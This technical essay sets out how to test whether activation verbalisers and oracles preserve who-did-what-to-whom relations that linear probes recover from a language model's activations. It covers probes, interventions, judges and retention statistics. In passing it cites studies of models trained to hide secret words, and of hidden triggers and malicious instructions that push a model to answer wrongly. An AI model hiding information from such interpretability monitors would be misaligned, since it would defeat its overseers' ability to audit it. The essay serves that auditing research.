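If a model represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, swapping Ana and Ben would not change the sum, because a + b = b + a, where a and b are the vectors for the two names. No probe of any kind could then recover which of them is the plaintiff.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way round this, the tensor product representation. It gives each role a vector too, multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector, and adds up the resulting tables of products. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that a language model's activations are approximately linear transformations of such sums. For a lawsuit, this amounts to

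h = P a + D b + k

The matrix P transforms the vector of whoever is the plaintiff, D does the same for the defendant, and k is the part that both versions share. Exchanging the names gives P b + D a + k, so the two activations differ by

(P − D)(a − b)

This is zero if both roles transform the names in the same way, as in a plain sum. Otherwise it generally isn't.

For example, let a = (1, 0) represent Ana and b = (0, 1) represent Ben. Let P copy a name's vector into the first two places of a four-number activation, and let D copy it into the last two. With k = 0, "Ana sued Ben" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Ben sued Ana" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), while the plain sum a + b is (1, 1) for both sentences.

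To find the plaintiff, we only need the first two places. In general, we need a matrix U that undoes P and cancels D, so that U(h − k) = a whoever the defendant is. Smolensky calls this step unbinding. We then compare the result with the vector for each name to get the probe's scores. Every step is linear, so an ordinary linear probe can learn the whole calculation. A second probe with its own matrix recovers the defendant.

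It may seem simpler to train one probe to answer "is the order right?" for all names, but this can fail even when the role probes are perfect. Suppose Ana sued Ben, Ben sued Cleo and Cleo sued Ana. The single probe has to accept these three sentences and reject their reversals, so with weights w it needs

w · (P − D)(a − b) > 0
w · (P − D)(b − c) > 0
w · (P − D)(c − a) > 0

where c is Cleo's vector. The differences a − b, b − c and c − a add up to zero, so the left-hand sides do too, and they can't all be positive. The role probes have no such difficulty, because they name the plaintiff and the defendant and leave the comparison with the record to the tester.

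Changing the label doesn't help much. If "yes" means that the alphabetically earlier name is the plaintiff, the probe can learn a ranking of the training names, which is no use for new names. If "yes" means that the first person mentioned is the plaintiff, the label works for any names, but in the four-sentence design it is "yes" for every active sentence and "no" for every passive one, so the probe would only be detecting the passive.

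To test the probe on names it was not trained on, the tester can supply each name as a second input. The score for a name with vector n is n · U h plus a constant, where h is the activation and U is a matrix fitted on the training names. In the test, the probe gets two new names and picks the one with the higher score. For any given name, the score is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant.

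The formula also changes how to estimate the relation's share of the variance, because the relation vector, half of (P − D)(a − b), now varies with the names. Its average over many pairs may be close to zero, so the tester should average the squared lengths of the vectors instead of squaring the length of their average. Dawlah and colleagues succeeded with one direction for all names, which suggests that some activations hold roles in the simpler form, so both forms are worth trying.

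A linear probe can miss information that a model holds in another form. Zhang and McCoy trained a small recurrent network to compress six numbers into one vector and output them in reverse order. It did so without error, so the vector contained all six. Yet a linear probe recovered the first number only 58.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A failed probe is inconclusive, so the tester should leave that relation out instead of counting it as absent.

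### What linear probes have recovered

Zhang and McCoy's own probes come closest to the case of Ana and Ben. Their 29,645 sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef", combine 77 occupations with five verbs. On embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for search, the probes identified the subject and the object with accuracies between 96.5% and 99.9%, compared with 1.3% for guessing among the occupations. Zhang and McCoy also report high accuracy for three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the last layer's activation at the full stop.

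They then fitted the tensor product formula to the activations. It accounted for 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models and 64–74% in the language models. Probes they calculated from the formula, without separate training, scored 89.6–100% on the sentence embeddings. This is good evidence that the embeddings record which word is in which place in the sentence, although sentences that differ in only three words are an easy case for any formula.

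It is less clear whether those places correspond to roles. Every sentence was active, so the subject was always the first noun, and a probe for "first noun" would have scored just as well. Zhang and McCoy also split the data randomly by sentence, so the probes had seen the same occupations in training. Passive sentences and unseen nouns would make this a much stronger test of who did what to whom.

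Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models represent which attribute belongs to which person. They used texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that models mark a name and its attribute with matching vectors, which they call binding identifiers. Changing these vectors changed which city the model assigned to which person.

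Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) introduced a method for reading relations from activations in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens, then compare the binding information at those tokens to decide which belong together. This produces statements such as "Greg is a nurse". The method generalised from simple templates to short stories and Spanish translations. But it reads several activations at once, so its success doesn't show that any single activation holds the whole statement.

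A larger literature concerns facts that a model learned in training. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the activation at "France" leads to "Paris" by a linear route. They approximated the model's computation near a few example subjects by a matrix W and a constant, and predicted the model's output state as

o ≈ βW s + b

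where s is the activation at the subject's last token and β a scaling factor. The prediction is faithful if its top-ranked word matches the model's own answer.

How well this works depends strongly on the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, applied the method to OLMo-3-7B and found a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They could predict much of this variation from the model's likely continuations of each subject's name followed by the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The two examples fit this pattern, since a country is closely associated with its capital but few people are known for their fathers.

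The newer probes are trained directly on many examples. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict the first token of an answer from the activation at the end of the subject's name, and tested it only on subjects absent from its training data. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, restricted to those that each of three models could recall, the probe's top prediction was right 53–55% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14–18%.

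Valer and colleagues went beyond subjects and objects to properties of whole sentences. A probe given only the sentence closely matched Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for past, present and future tense, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.02, where zero is a perfect match. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the divergence was about 0.23.

These studies don't show that a model's activation records who sued whom. An activation at "France" can contain Paris because the two often appeared together in training, but nothing about the name Ana suggests that she is suing anyone. The studies do show that results for one relation or model can't be assumed to hold for another, so a tester has to run the probe on the model and relations under test.

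### Choosing the layer and the token

An NLA usually reads activations from one fixed layer, and the probe has to read the same one. If a probe recovers the plaintiff from layer 25 but not from layer 18, the layer 18 activation may not contain that information for a verbaliser to describe. Probing every layer can help explain a failure, but the layer should be chosen using separate validation data. With 100 independent test items and probes whose true accuracy is 50%, the best of 32 layers could easily score around 60% by chance.

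Ravfogel and colleagues' probes did best between 50% and 80% of the way through the models. Valer and colleagues found surface features in early layers and found that more abstract properties were strongest in the middle layers. Both results describe the depth at which a property is readable. The parts of a fact may also start to influence the model's output at different depths.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the kind of fact and the entity separately by moving the activation at the last token from one prompt to another. If the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the language of France, the answer "French" shows that the kind of fact has carried over. To test the entity, the donor prompt asks for the capital of Japan, and the answer "Tokyo" shows that the entity has carried over. In four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters,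 the kind of fact took effect 10 to 16 layers before the entity. In Llama-3-8B, the kind of fact began to take effect at layer 10 and the entity at layer 20.

When Agarwal moved the activation at the entity's own token in the early and middle layers, the new entity carried over in 90–100% of cases, compared with about 2% for the activation at the last token. The model seems to bring the entity to the last token only in its later layers.

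Agarwal uses "relation" to mean a type of fact, such as capital-of, and the experiments don't involve roles. The order may also differ for sentences like "Ana sued Ben". But the experiments show how a middle-layer activation could represent a lawsuit before the names have any influence there. An explanation that mentions a lawsuit but no names might then be accurate. Probes for the event, the plaintiff and the defendant at the same layer would show whether it was.

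The full stop is the natural token to test because it is the same in all four sentences and the model has read everything by then. At the last name in the sentence, the activation contains that name simply because it is the current word, which gives the probe a cue about order. Neither token's activation is certain to hold the whole relation.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) investigated where models keep relations stated in a prompt, using 11 open models and 14 types of reasoning task. In one task, they used a prompt in which Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and a second prompt with the same relations between Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", at all layers.

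If the activations at "Eve" had carried the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model should have answered "Daisy" when asked who Eve's mother was. Instead it answered "Alice", because Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family without keeping her link to Daisy. The pattern held across the tasks and models, provided the model could do the reasoning.

The result suggests that the activations at a name hold the name and a marker for its place in the structure, while the other participant's name stays at its own token. Qin and colleagues find that the two parts approximately add:

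activation at a name ≈ vector for the name + vector for its place

Addition is enough here because each participant has a separate token. If a model added the vectors for both participants into one activation, swapping the participants would give the same sum, and the relation would be lost. To keep the roles distinct in a single activation, the model would need something like the matrices P and D.

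A verbaliser that reads only the activation at "Eve" may therefore be correct when it describes a daughter without naming her mother. The experiment can't rule out that the activation contains the name in a form the model didn't use, so the tester still needs a probe at that token. An activation oracle that receives the activations from the whole sentence could reconstruct the relation from its parts.

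When Qin and colleagues asked about an implied relation, such as who Alice's granddaughter was, the models mostly worked out the answer from the two stated links after reading the question. In some cases, especially with family trees, later tokens already seemed to hold the combined relation. An explanation of an earlier activation therefore shouldn't lose marks for omitting an implied relation unless a probe can find that relation in the activation.

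The direction of the question also matters. Qin and colleagues edited a small part of what the model stores for later tokens to look up. The model then answered that Beth's mother was Daisy, but still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, because the two questions relied on different stored entries. A tester should therefore run probes for both participants, since a successful probe for the plaintiff doesn't guarantee that the defendant is readable.

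### Testing whether the model uses the relation

Even a probe that passes every control may be reading something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that when a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger or a gender stereotype led the model to answer wrongly, the statements from their probes tended to stay true to the text. The activations held the correct relation, but it did not determine the model's answer.

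An intervention tests whether the model uses an activation by changing it and observing what the model does next. For example, the researcher runs the model on "Ana sued Ben." followed by a question about who brought the case, and replaces the activation at the full stop with the one from "Ben sued Ana." If the answer changes from Ana to Ben, the model relied on that activation. To test the probe's direction, the researcher changes the activation only along that direction.

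A changed answer also needs controls, because a badly damaged activation could produce a wrong name. One control is a random change of the same size, which should not cause the same switch. In Agarwal's experiments, replacing the activation with random numbers produced the predicted switches in at most 0.8% of cases. A second control is to ask about something the intervention should not affect, such as what the dispute was about.

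Zhang and McCoy used prompts in which a linguist sees a student and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". They replaced activations one at a time with those from a prompt about a different person, then repeated the experiment with changes calculated from the tensor product formula. The two interventions had almost identical effects across layers and tokens, with correlations above 0.999 in three models. But the right answer was always the first noun in the prompt, so the model could have succeeded by tracking position instead of roles.

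Qin and colleagues' intervention bears more directly on roles. They subtracted the activations for a name in one place from those for the same name in another, which cancelled the name and left a vector for the change of place. They then added this vector to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, in a prompt whose names weren't used to calculate it. The models mostly answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. Swapping only the information about where the first two names stood in the prompt had little effect, so the models weren't simply using the word order.

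If the answer doesn't change, the activation at the full stop may still hold the roles, because the model can answer by attending to "Ana", "sued" and "Ben" instead. Replacing the activations of the whole sentence would show whether the model uses the relation at all, and repeating this for smaller groups of tokens would show where.

A tester can measure the gap between the probe and the verbaliser without checking whether the relation affects what the model does. But for an auditor who wants to know why the model acted as it did, a missing relation matters much more if changing it would have changed what the model did.

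## Scoring the explanation and computing the gap

Once a probe has recovered the plaintiff from the activation, the tester needs a comparable score for the verbaliser. The tester can let the verbaliser write freely and look for the relation in its text, ask it who sued whom, or ignore its writing and compare the probabilities it gives to "Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana".

| Method | What the verbaliser receives | What the tester records | What the score measures |
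|---|---|---|---|
| Free explanation | The activation | A judge's verdict on the text | What the verbaliser volunteers |
| Direct question | The activation and a question | The answer | What it can answer |
| Candidate scoring | The activation and both statements | The more probable statement | What it prefers |

The hypothesis is about descriptions, so the free explanation is the main test. The other two help to interpret a poor result.

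### Reading a free explanation

A judge, usually another language model, reads hundreds of explanations and classifies how each one assigns the roles. The judge must not see the input. If it has seen "Ana sued Ben", it may read that meaning into "Ana and Ben's lawsuit", which doesn't specify who sued whom. It should get only the explanation and the two candidate statements, in random order, and reply with one of them or with "not stated". Without the third option, it would have to pick a statement even when the explanation supports neither, and flattened relations would be scored as a mixture of correct and reversed ones.

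The judge also shouldn't give credit for near misses, although this is reasonable in other tests. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide a word such as "leaf" and asked activation oracles to name it. They measured how often the answer contained the word and how often Claude Sonnet accepted the answer as the word or a close associate. In one setting, the two scores were 35% and 51%. A close associate is a useful clue to a hidden word, but a judge that accepts close associates could mark "Ben sued Ana" as correct when the right answer is "Ana sued Ben".

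### Asking a direct question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a verbaliser's unprompted description of an activation than to an oracle's answer to a question, because the question supplies the names and the event, which the oracle can use to guess a plausible answer.

The wording of the questions also affects the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their autoencoders' verbalisers into activation oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" A tester should therefore average over several wordings and put each name first half the time. Yes-or-no questions should be asked in both directions, so that an oracle that says yes to both "Did Ana sue Ben?" and "Did Ben sue Ana?" scores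 50%, the same as guessing.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, report that oracles often give answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invent details when pushed to be specific. They also describe a confound they call text inversion, in which the oracle paraphrases the text near the activation instead of reading anything deeper. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that training data designed to avoid text inversion produced modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

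Text inversion is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a model is planning, but less so here, because the relation is in the input text. An oracle that rebuilt "Ana sued Ben" from the activation would have kept the relation.

### Scoring both statements

A verbaliser is a language model, so it assigns a probability to any text, including text it would never write. The tester can feed it the activation h and compute

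S(h) = log P("Ana sued Ben" | h) − log P("Ben sued Ana" | h)

A positive score S means the verbaliser gives "Ana sued Ben" a higher probability than "Ben sued Ana". The raw score can mislead, because the verbaliser may give one sentence a higher probability whatever the activation. Suppose S is −0.7 for the activation from "Ana sued Ben" and −1.7 for the one from "Ben sued Ana". Both scores are negative, so "Ben sued Ana" is the answer each time, and only one of the two is right. If S is −1.2 with no activation, subtracting that baseline leaves +0.5 and −0.5, and both answers are right.

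Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured how much difference candidate scoring makes. Each model they used hid one of 20 words. They asked four oracles for the hidden word, with 6,000 samples per oracle, and compared each oracle's free answer with the most probable of the 20 candidates.

| Oracle for | Free answer correct | Best-scoring candidate correct |
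|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Random guessing among 20 words would be right only 5% of the time, so luck explains little of the improvement. Of the wrong free answers, 98–100% named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In 32–48% of these cases, candidate scoring still found the right word. Even when Torrielli and colleagues sampled twenty free answers and none contained the word, candidate scoring found it about a quarter of the time.

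Their explanation is surface form competition. A model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so a generic answer takes probability away from a specific one. "A lawsuit involving Ana and Ben" could take probability away from "Ana sued Ben" in this way. A verbaliser might then give the correct statement ten times the probability of the reversed one and still write the flattened version nearly every time. Candidate scoring would show that the activation affects the relative probability of the two statements, but someone reading the verbaliser's explanations would rarely learn who sued whom.

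Torrielli and colleagues also asked the oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were useless because one oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. To measure a verbaliser's confidence, a tester should use its probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers.

### Controls for the judge and the verbaliser

To test the judge, the tester can include explanations whose correct verdict is known. Some should state the relation in the active voice and some in the passive. Others should name both participants without saying which has which role, with each name coming first equally often.

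The tester should report how often the judge is right for each type of planted statement, because overall agreement with human graders can hide errors on some types. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one of their graders, which looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, against 186 hand-graded explanations and found 97% agreement. But if three quarters of the explanations in a role test leave the roles open, a judge that always replies "not stated" will agree with a careful human 75% of the time.

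Random errors by the judge can also go unnoticed. If the judge finds roles in 5% of 160 silent explanations and picks a side by chance, it adds about four correct verdicts and four reversed ones. The accuracy stays the same, but the number of reversals is too high. It is worse if the judge assumes that the first person named is the plaintiff. If the verbaliser tends to mention plaintiffs first, the judge will credit it with relations it never stated.

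The verbaliser needs its own controls. Running it without an activation, or with the average activation, shows what it writes by default. Running it on another input's activation while keeping the original question and answer should reduce accuracy to chance. The most informative other input is the role-swapped partner. Suppose an oracle is asked who sued, and it answers "Ana" for 80% of activations from "Ana sued Ben" and 70% of those from "Ben sued Ana". Its accuracy is 80% on the first sentence but only 55% across both.

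The last control is to answer the question from the input text alone. In a role test, accuracy should be nearly 100%, because the text states who sued whom. A much lower score means the questions are unclear or the judge is poor. A high score on this control means something different in tests of what a model knows.

### When the answer doesn't come from the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the usual tests of verbalisers require activations. The tests cover facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the currency test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the verbaliser the same questions and the original text, but no activations.

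With Llama-3.1-8B, a verbaliser trained on Pan and colleagues' data and the copy given only the text were both right 64% of the time on average, while Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy scored 68%, the trained verbaliser 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Good results on these tests therefore don't show that a verbaliser reads knowledge stored in the target model.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this method again averaged 64%. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

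Patchscopes produces one output for each layer into which the researcher patches the activation. Li and colleagues followed earlier work in counting it as correct if any of these outputs contained the answer. When they used a single source layer and a single target layer, the average score fell from 38% to about 10%. In a role test with only two possible answers, accepting any of 32 attempts would make almost every verbaliser look perfect.

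To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, and the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalisers' answers about this second model matched the original stereotyped attributes more often than the shuffled ones it had learned. In a third version, both the people and the attributes were made up, and both methods scored 0% on every attribute.

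The zeros arise partly because a verbaliser can hardly name a country whose invented name was not in its training data. So Li and colleagues also trained the verbaliser on the invented facts, after which it was right 24% of the time, averaged over the six attributes. But it averaged 27% when given activations from a target model that had never been trained on those facts, so it was getting the name from the activations and the facts from its own training.

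These experiments provide less evidence about what the verbaliser loses from the activation. Li and colleagues trained a probe on the invented facts, but its accuracy averaged only 25%, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. If the probe can barely recover a fact, the verbaliser's failure to report it can't count as a loss.

A role test avoids most of these problems. Li and colleagues point out that questions answerable from the input can show only whether information about the input has been *removed*, which is what a test of lost relations is meant to measure. The verbaliser's own knowledge is also little help with role-swapped pairs of reversible events.

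### A separate reader for the recovered text

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it isn't clear whether it failed to read the activation or misunderstood the question. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate these two steps in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their method, AVPO, trains one model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation at the last token, without seeing any question. A second model, which they leave unchanged, answers questions from the reconstruction alone. It does the same job as the blind judge of a free explanation.

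They first train the reconstructing model to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens. Then they sample eight reconstructions for each activation, score them, and train the model to prefer high-scoring reconstructions to low-scoring ones. The score combines how well the reconstruction supports a question about the text's gist, how well it supports a question about a detail, and how many names and numbers it shares with the source.

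The table gives results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. UAV is an earlier verbaliser from the same group. In the last row, the smaller Qwen3-4B does the reconstruction.

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| UAV | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 |
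| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, after four rounds | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The improvement is large, but Qwen3-32B both scored the reconstructions in training and answered and graded the gist and detail questions in the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to suit Qwen3-32B. The texts also became more repetitive. In the Llama version, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%.

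A second test used a different grader and included a floor, where the reader got no text, and a ceiling, where it got the original. In one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the reader identified the patient's sex 96% of the time from reconstructions made before preference training and 70% of the time from those made after it. The floor was also 70%, so the later reconstructions were no better than having no text. Recovery of the patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51 over the same training, with a floor of 0.11. Rewarding a text for gist can evidently make it lose a specific fact.

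Zhao and colleagues group entities, attributes and factual relations under "detail", so their scores don't separately measure how well relations were preserved. They also take their ceiling from the original text instead of a probe, so anything missing from a reconstruction may already have been missing from the activation at the last token.

### The gap and the retention

With a probe and a text score for the same property, the comparison takes two formulas:

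gap = probe accuracy − text accuracy

retention = (text accuracy − chance) / (probe accuracy − chance)

The gap is in percentage points. Retention is the share of the probe's advantage over guessing that remains in the text, so it is 0 if the text is no better than guessing and 1 if the text is as good as the probe.

Here is an invented example with 200 explanations. The test sentences use "sued" and "hired" equally often. The content question is whether the action was suing or hiring, and the relation question is who did it to whom. Each question has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

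| | Relation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Explanations right | 40 | 168 |
| Explanations wrong | 8 (reversed) | 16 |
| Explanations silent | 152 | 16 |
| Text accuracy | 58% | 88% |
| Gap | 36 points | 4 points |
| Retention | 0.18 | 0.90 |

An explanation that doesn't give the answer counts as half right, because a reader forced to choose would guess correctly half the time. For the relation, this gives a score of (40 + 76) / 200 = 58% and a retention of 0.08 / 0.44 = 0.18. Retention for content is 0.38 / 0.42 = 0.90.

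The evidence for selective loss is the difference between the retentions for content and for the relation, here 0.72. Low retention of the relation isn't enough by itself, because a verbaliser that wrote only about the weather would also have a retention near zero, but would do equally badly on content. Whether the verbaliser flattened the relation or left out a participant depends on what the 152 silent explanations contain, which this difference doesn't measure.

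With two possible answers, half credit for silence simplifies the retention to

retention = (right − reversed) / (total × (2 × probe accuracy − 1))

In the example this is 32 / (200 × 0.88) = 0.18. Only the difference between the numbers of right and reversed explanations counts, so very different verbalisers can have the same retention. A verbaliser would score 0.18 if it stated the relation correctly 32 times and left it out the other 168, but also if it stated the relation all 200 times and got 116 right and 84 reversed. An auditor could trust the first whenever it named a plaintiff, but the second would mislead them 84 times. The tester should publish the three counts along with the retention.

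Retention also becomes unstable when the probe is weak. If the probe scores 56% and the text 53%, retention is 0.5. But with 200 examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the ratio is uninformative. Retention is worth reporting only when the probe is well above chance.

### A paired confidence interval

The probe and the judge score the same sentences, and some sentences are harder than others for both. The uncertainty should therefore come from paired differences. Suppose the 200 explanations come from 50 sets of four sentences, as in the earlier design. For each set, the tester computes the relation gap and subtracts the content gap. The average over the 50 sets is 36 − 4 = 32 points. If these differences have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is 35 / √50 = 4.9 points, and the 95% interval is

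32 ± 2.01 × 4.9, or about 22 to 42 points

The factor 2.01 comes from the t distribution for 50 sets. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so chance is unlikely to explain the relation's larger gap in this example.

Retention is a ratio, so a confidence interval for the gap is easier to bootstrap than to calculate from a formula. The tester draws 50 sets at random with replacement, recomputes all four accuracies from the sets drawn, and subtracts one retention from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. With the numbers above, it would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. If the verbaliser writes several explanations for one activation, they must all stay in the same set, because they are not independent evidence. Torrielli and colleagues likewise resampled whole secret words, because 300 of their samples shared each word.

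The interval covers only variation among sentences. It treats the trained probe as fixed, and it can't show how another verb, layer or verbaliser would have done.

### Retention in a published comparison

*Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports the figures needed to calculate retention, although none of the six properties it tests is a relation between participants. Chalnev trained a probe for each property and had GPT-5 answer the same yes-or-no question from the verbaliser's description. The retentions below use the final-token results, with an assumed chance accuracy of 50%.

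| Property | Probe | Reader of the description | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% | 0.94 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% | 0.94 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% | 0.83 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% | 0.58 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% | 0.36 |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% | 0.01 |

The probe did better every time, but retention ranges from near zero to near one. Chalnev suspected that the verbaliser did badly on language because it had trained only on English text. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%, raising retention to 0.58. So a retention near zero can result from a gap in the training data rather than from structure.

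The invented example compared the relation with a single content property. If that property had been the person's gender, content retention might have been 0.36, and the difference would have looked much smaller. Retention of 0.18 for the relation is notable only if it is lower than retention for a range of content properties that the probe reads about equally well.

The descriptions' scores may also be slightly too high, because GPT-5 received weights along with the text. These weights showed which words were most informative to the reconstructor, and an ordinary reader wouldn't have them.

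Chalnev also compared descriptions with a probe on multiplication, using activations taken just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the probe identified the first digit every time. The description contained the right first digit in 52% of 50 cases and the full answer in none. The 52% may overstate how well the descriptions preserved the first digit, because the verbaliser mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem, and many answers begin with 1.

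The same verbaliser scored 95.7% on a retrieval test. Chalnev turned each of 1,000 activations into a description and back into an activation, then checked whether the closest match among the 1,000 was the original. Chalnev calls this a sanity check on the training cycle and doesn't treat it as evidence that the descriptions are good.

As with the image–text models, retrieval can succeed without relations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which names, topic and style can supply. Who sued whom would matter only if the pool also contained the role-swapped partner. In Denamganaï's experiment with a released natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor ranked the true explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true explanation above a version with one false claim in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from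 chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

### Training a reader for the text

The comparison so far favours the probe, which is trained on hundreds of labelled activations for this one question. The verbaliser produces its text without being given the question, and the judge reads that text without any training for the task. Part of the gap could come from this difference in training.

The tester can fix this by training a classifier on the explanations, using the same labels and train/test split as the probe. The classifier has to be sensitive to word order, so a small fine-tuned language model would do. To stop it from memorising names, the tester can replace the two names in each explanation with X and Y, assigned at random, and train it to predict whether X or Y is the plaintiff.

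Suppose this trained reader scores 70% in the invented example, compared with 58% for the judge and 94% for the probe. The text then contains more information about the roles than the judge's score indicated, perhaps because the verbaliser usually puts the plaintiff first in phrases like "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben". Retention for the trained reader is 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.45. The remaining 24-point gap to the probe is a better estimate of what the text lost, although a larger classifier or more training data might narrow it further.

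The 58% is still the right figure for an auditor, who reads explanations as ordinary English and doesn't know about the habit with names. A report should include both scores because they measure different things.

Rewriting the explanations helps show where the extra 12 points come from. If another model paraphrases them without seeing the inputs and the trained reader falls back to 58%, the explanations conveyed the roles through wording or the order of names rather than plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points, and found only small drops in the FVE. They took this as evidence against a hidden code, but the result doesn't rule out a code for roles, because a relation that accounts for 2% of the variance could disappear and lower the FVE by only 0.02.

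### Why the text can beat a linear probe

It may seem that the text can never do better than the probe, since the verbaliser has only the activation to work from. The data-processing inequality makes part of this idea exact. If the explanation depends on the roles only through the activation, then

I(roles; explanation) ≤ I(roles; activation)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When both role assignments are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the roles. The verbaliser can't add information about the roles beyond what the activation contains, so the best possible reader of the text can't do better than the best possible reader of the activation.

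In the invented example, the probe is right 94% of the time, so the activation holds at least 0.67 bits of information about the roles. The judge's verdicts hold about 0.08 bits, because only 48 of the 200 explanations specify the roles and 8 of those are wrong. The trained reader would find more information in the same texts.

But a linear probe can miss information that a verbaliser can use. If an activation recorded only name order and voice, as two separate features, a linear probe could get at most 75% right. A verbaliser has many layers that can combine them, and might reach 95%. Its retention would then be 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect that verbalisers may be able to read information stored in nonlinear form, which linear probes miss. A retention well above 1 is therefore a reason to try a quadratic probe or a small neural network before drawing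 any conclusion about the verbaliser. A probe can also score lower than the verbaliser because it has too few training examples, whereas the verbaliser has already learned about language from far more text.

The inequality also doesn't distinguish what the target model has learned from what the verbaliser has learned. In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented people, each name determined the person's favourite food. An activation that held the name therefore had mutual information with the food, even when the target model had never learned it, and the verbaliser could state the food correctly without breaking the inequality. Role-swapped pairs avoid this problem because both sentences contain the same names, so knowing the names still leaves one full bit of uncertainty about who sued whom.

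## Telling a lost relation from an ordinary omission

In the invented example, a probe recovers the roles from 94% of the activations, but 152 of the 200 explanations leave it unclear who sued or hired whom, which is why so little of the probe's advantage survives in the text. But any short description of a long vector leaves things out, and if these explanations omitted places and dates just as often, losing the relation would be an ordinary omission. The tester therefore needs to check what the 152 explanations contain, and compare the relation with another detail that we would equally expect the verbaliser to mention.

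### Coding the explanations

The table lists six outcomes, with an example of each for the activation after "Ana sued Ben" and invented counts for the 200 explanations.

| Outcome | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "Ana has brought a case against Ben" | 40 |
| Reversed | "Ben has brought a case against Ana" | 8 |
| Flattened | "a court case with Ana and Ben as the parties" | 112 |
| Replaced by an invented relation | "Ana and Ben are suing their landlord" | 0 |
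| One participant missing | "a court case brought by Ana" | 30 |
| Both missing | "a civil case over money" | 10 |

In this simplified example, all 16 explanations that confused suing with hiring omit at least one person, so none counts as replaced.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a similar scheme for sentences that language models write from lists of facts. It separates reversed relations, which swap the entities' roles, from incorrect ones, which connect the right entities in the wrong way. But it puts missing entities and missing relations in a single category, omissions. A test for flattening has to split that category, because a missing entity counts as dropout rather than flattening.

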